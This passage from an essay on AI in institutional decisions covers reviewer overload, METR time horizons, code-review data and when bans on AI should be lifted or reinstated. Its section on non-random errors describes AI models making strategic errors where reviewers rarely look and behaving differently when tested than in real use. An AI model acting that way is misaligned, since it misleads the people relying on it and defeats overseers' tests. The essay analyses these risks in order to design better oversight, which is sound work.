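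Institutions can partly counteract the loss of attention by adding errors on purpose. Airport software inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. A court or hospital could mix known AI errors into its reviewers' cases, as long as it removed them before anyone acted on them. This would keep errors from becoming so rare that reviewers stop looking for them, and would measure how many they catch.

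### More output than people can check

More capable AI can take on longer pieces of work, which take longer to review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

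If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a reviewer needs nearly three hours to check a 27-hour task. The reviewer can't safely skip the check, because a model fails half of the tasks at the limit of its time horizon.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons are also much shorter at higher reliability. Margondai and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the horizon at 80% success is about a quarter of the horizon at 50%.

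In everyday work, the tasks AI can reliably complete may be even shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with AI's performance on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation suggests that AI can complete tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80% success, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Even if these lower figures are right, reviewers may fall behind, because an AI can produce many short pieces of work.

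He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of code changes with AI. By April 2026 it had succeeded:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
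| Changes that an automated AI reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Both before and after the increase, people approved about half of all changes without writing anything. In some of these cases the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found no problem, and in others the reviewer may not have read it at all.

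Nearly a third of the changes went through without human review, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the company saw no sudden drop in quality. This supports letting AI decide more code changes alone. Perhaps the human reviews the company gave up had caught few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones.

But reversals are a weak test, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and fewer people were reading the code. Reversals also don't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out such damage. And since developers made more changes, the total number of reversals rose even though the share of changes reversed held steady.

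Other evidence shows reviewers doing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people formally reviewed about 80% of code changes with no trace of AI, and that the share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI and 46% for the rest. Some of the changes without traces were probably AI-written too, but the size of the fall suggests that overloaded reviewers may also check human work less closely.

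AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes needed about the same number of rounds as human-written ones but took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

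Giving reviewers more time would help only if they understood what they were checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect evidence on people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. Agents ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. Experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which a company's next model, if trained on careless approvals, may learn to produce whatever tired people accept.

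If an institution's reviewers cannot keep up, the AI is effectively deciding many cases alone, whatever the official policy. The institution could limit the AI's output to what people can check, or openly let the AI decide minor cases so that people have time for the serious ones. A software company can get by with less checking because it can usually undo a bad change quickly, but a court that issued three times as many judgments with half as much scrutiny could not quickly undo the bad ones.

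### Errors that are not random

So far, the AI's errors have been failures to find the right answer. An AI could also give wrong answers strategically, when they serve some aim. That aim might come from someone who tampered with the system or be an unintended result of training. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

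Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of error. Suppose two AIs are each 99% accurate, choosing the wrong supplier for ten of a city's 1,000 contracts. One makes its mistakes at random, and they affect about 1% of the city's spending, while the other makes them on the ten largest contracts, which account for half.

A test on past cases may also miss strategic errors completely. If an AI makes no severe errors on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, an institution can normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the AI behaves in real use as it did in the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If an AI gave harmful advice only when it was not being tested, increasing the test from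 3,000 cases to a million would not reveal the problem.

Reviewers offer less protection against strategic errors, because an AI could make them where reviewers rarely look or lack the knowledge to object. Staff who catch 60% of planted errors in a test may catch fewer of these. A second AI that checks the first may not help if both are versions of the same model. Excluding AI from the decision doesn't depend on anyone spotting the error, but the exclusion has to cover AI summaries of the file too.

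This is not a good reason to exclude AI from every decision. Suppose an office handles 100,000 cases a year, its staff make 50 errors per 1,000 cases without AI, and AI alone makes 10. Excluding the AI causes 4,000 extra errors a year. If the yearly chance of a strategic failure is 1%, exclusion is worthwhile only if that failure would do at least as much harm as 400,000 ordinary errors. Harm on that scale is easy to imagine if the AI controls a power grid or advises on a nuclear launch, but hard to imagine in an office that handles only 100,000 cases a year.

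The 1% is a guess, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. The concern applies much more to general-purpose models that plan and act over many steps than to software that only scores mammograms, which probably can't distinguish a test scan from a real one.

### Two opposed conclusions

As AI improves, some people conclude that capable systems should decide alone wherever outcomes can be checked. They argue that an institution can measure the error rate and correct the system when errors rise, while reviewers add delay and may introduce more errors than they remove. Others conclude that the most consequential decisions should stay closed to AI for longer, because a more capable AI is harder to supervise and a strategic error by it could do more damage.

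Software developers are already having a version of this argument. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck holding back AI's benefits, and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM takes the first position to its limit, instructing that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

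The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because someone can let AI approve routine insurance claims and still keep it out of decisions about war. They do conflict over decisions that are consequential but hard to check, such as whether to take a child from its parents or how to respond to a new epidemic. The disagreement is over whether an AI's good record on checkable cases predicts how it will behave on cases that nobody can check until the harm is done. If it does, excluding a more accurate AI from these decisions causes needless harm, but if it doesn't, even an excellent record is little reassurance.

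Recent tests give some reason to doubt the premise where ability is concerned. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful answers, which is harder when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm.

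This gap may close, as others have. Even then, we would still be uncertain whether the AI's aims were sound, because an AI with excellent judgement could use it to mislead. People have no proven record on many of these decisions either. For example, no general's error rate on nuclear launches has been tested. The case for keeping such decisions with people therefore depends less on their accuracy than on our longer experience of human motives and the fact that many people would have to go wrong together.

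Researchers could test part of the premise by having an AI record its judgements on hard cases now, without anyone acting on them, and scoring those judgements years later, when the outcomes are known. The scores would show how well the AI's results on easily checked cases predict its results on hard ones. By then, however, developers would have replaced the AI several times.

### Review dates for bans

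A ban based on an AI's error rate can soon lose its justification. AI was less accurate than the best human forecasters in October 2025 but matched them by July 2026. An institution that banned AI forecasts that autumn because people were more accurate would have needed a new reason within nine months. If AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. A ban with no review date would stay in force anyway, and staff whose jobs it protected would have a reason to defend it.

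A longer time horizon doesn't mean that an AI reads scans or case files better, so the review date should prompt a fresh test. If nobody runs the test, a ban imposed because of ordinary, reversible errors should lapse, because otherwise an institution could keep a worse procedure just by failing to check. A ban imposed because of irreversible harm or strategic error should continue until the AI passes.

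When the institution adopts the ban, it should write down the test for lifting it. Otherwise opponents of AI can raise the standard each time a system meets it, and suppliers can choose whichever measure makes their product look best. The test should compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone on recent cases, and count severe errors separately. The AI should run on live cases, with no one acting on its output and nothing to mark the cases as a test, so that it is harder for the AI to behave differently than it would in normal use. Reviewers should see errors about as rarely as they would in real work, which means reading many cases. If one output in 100 is wrong, they have to read 10,000 cases to see 100 errors.

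Some bans need a test of something other than accuracy. Whether to lift the NIH's ban on AI in grant review depends on whether applications would stay confidential. For a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, no accuracy test could be enough, because there is no set of past launches to test on. Reviewers of that ban could instead check whether researchers have found a way to verify a model's aims without relying on its past answers.

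An institution that lifts a ban should also decide in advance when to reinstate it. Reasons could include a new or updated model from the supplier, a new law that changes the cases, or reviewers missing more planted errors than they did in the test. They could also include an audit that finds a severe error, or evidence that the model behaves differently when it is being watched. In the most dangerous of these situations, the institution should suspend the AI before investigating.

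For ordinary errors, the threshold for suspending the AI has to allow for chance. Suppose an AI and its reviewers handle 1,000 cases a month and let through eight errors on average. Even if their underlying error rate stays the same, they will let through 14 or more in a month about once every two and a half years. If the institution suspended the AI at nine errors, it would do so in about four months out of ten and lose much of the benefit of using it.

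An institution can reinstate a ban on AI only if its staff can take the work back. The company that He and colleagues describe could not quickly restore its old level of human review, because its code changes had tripled while its number of reviewers had grown by only half. A hospital or court that lifts a ban therefore needs to either keep enough staff who still practise without AI or plan to handle fewer cases while the AI is off.
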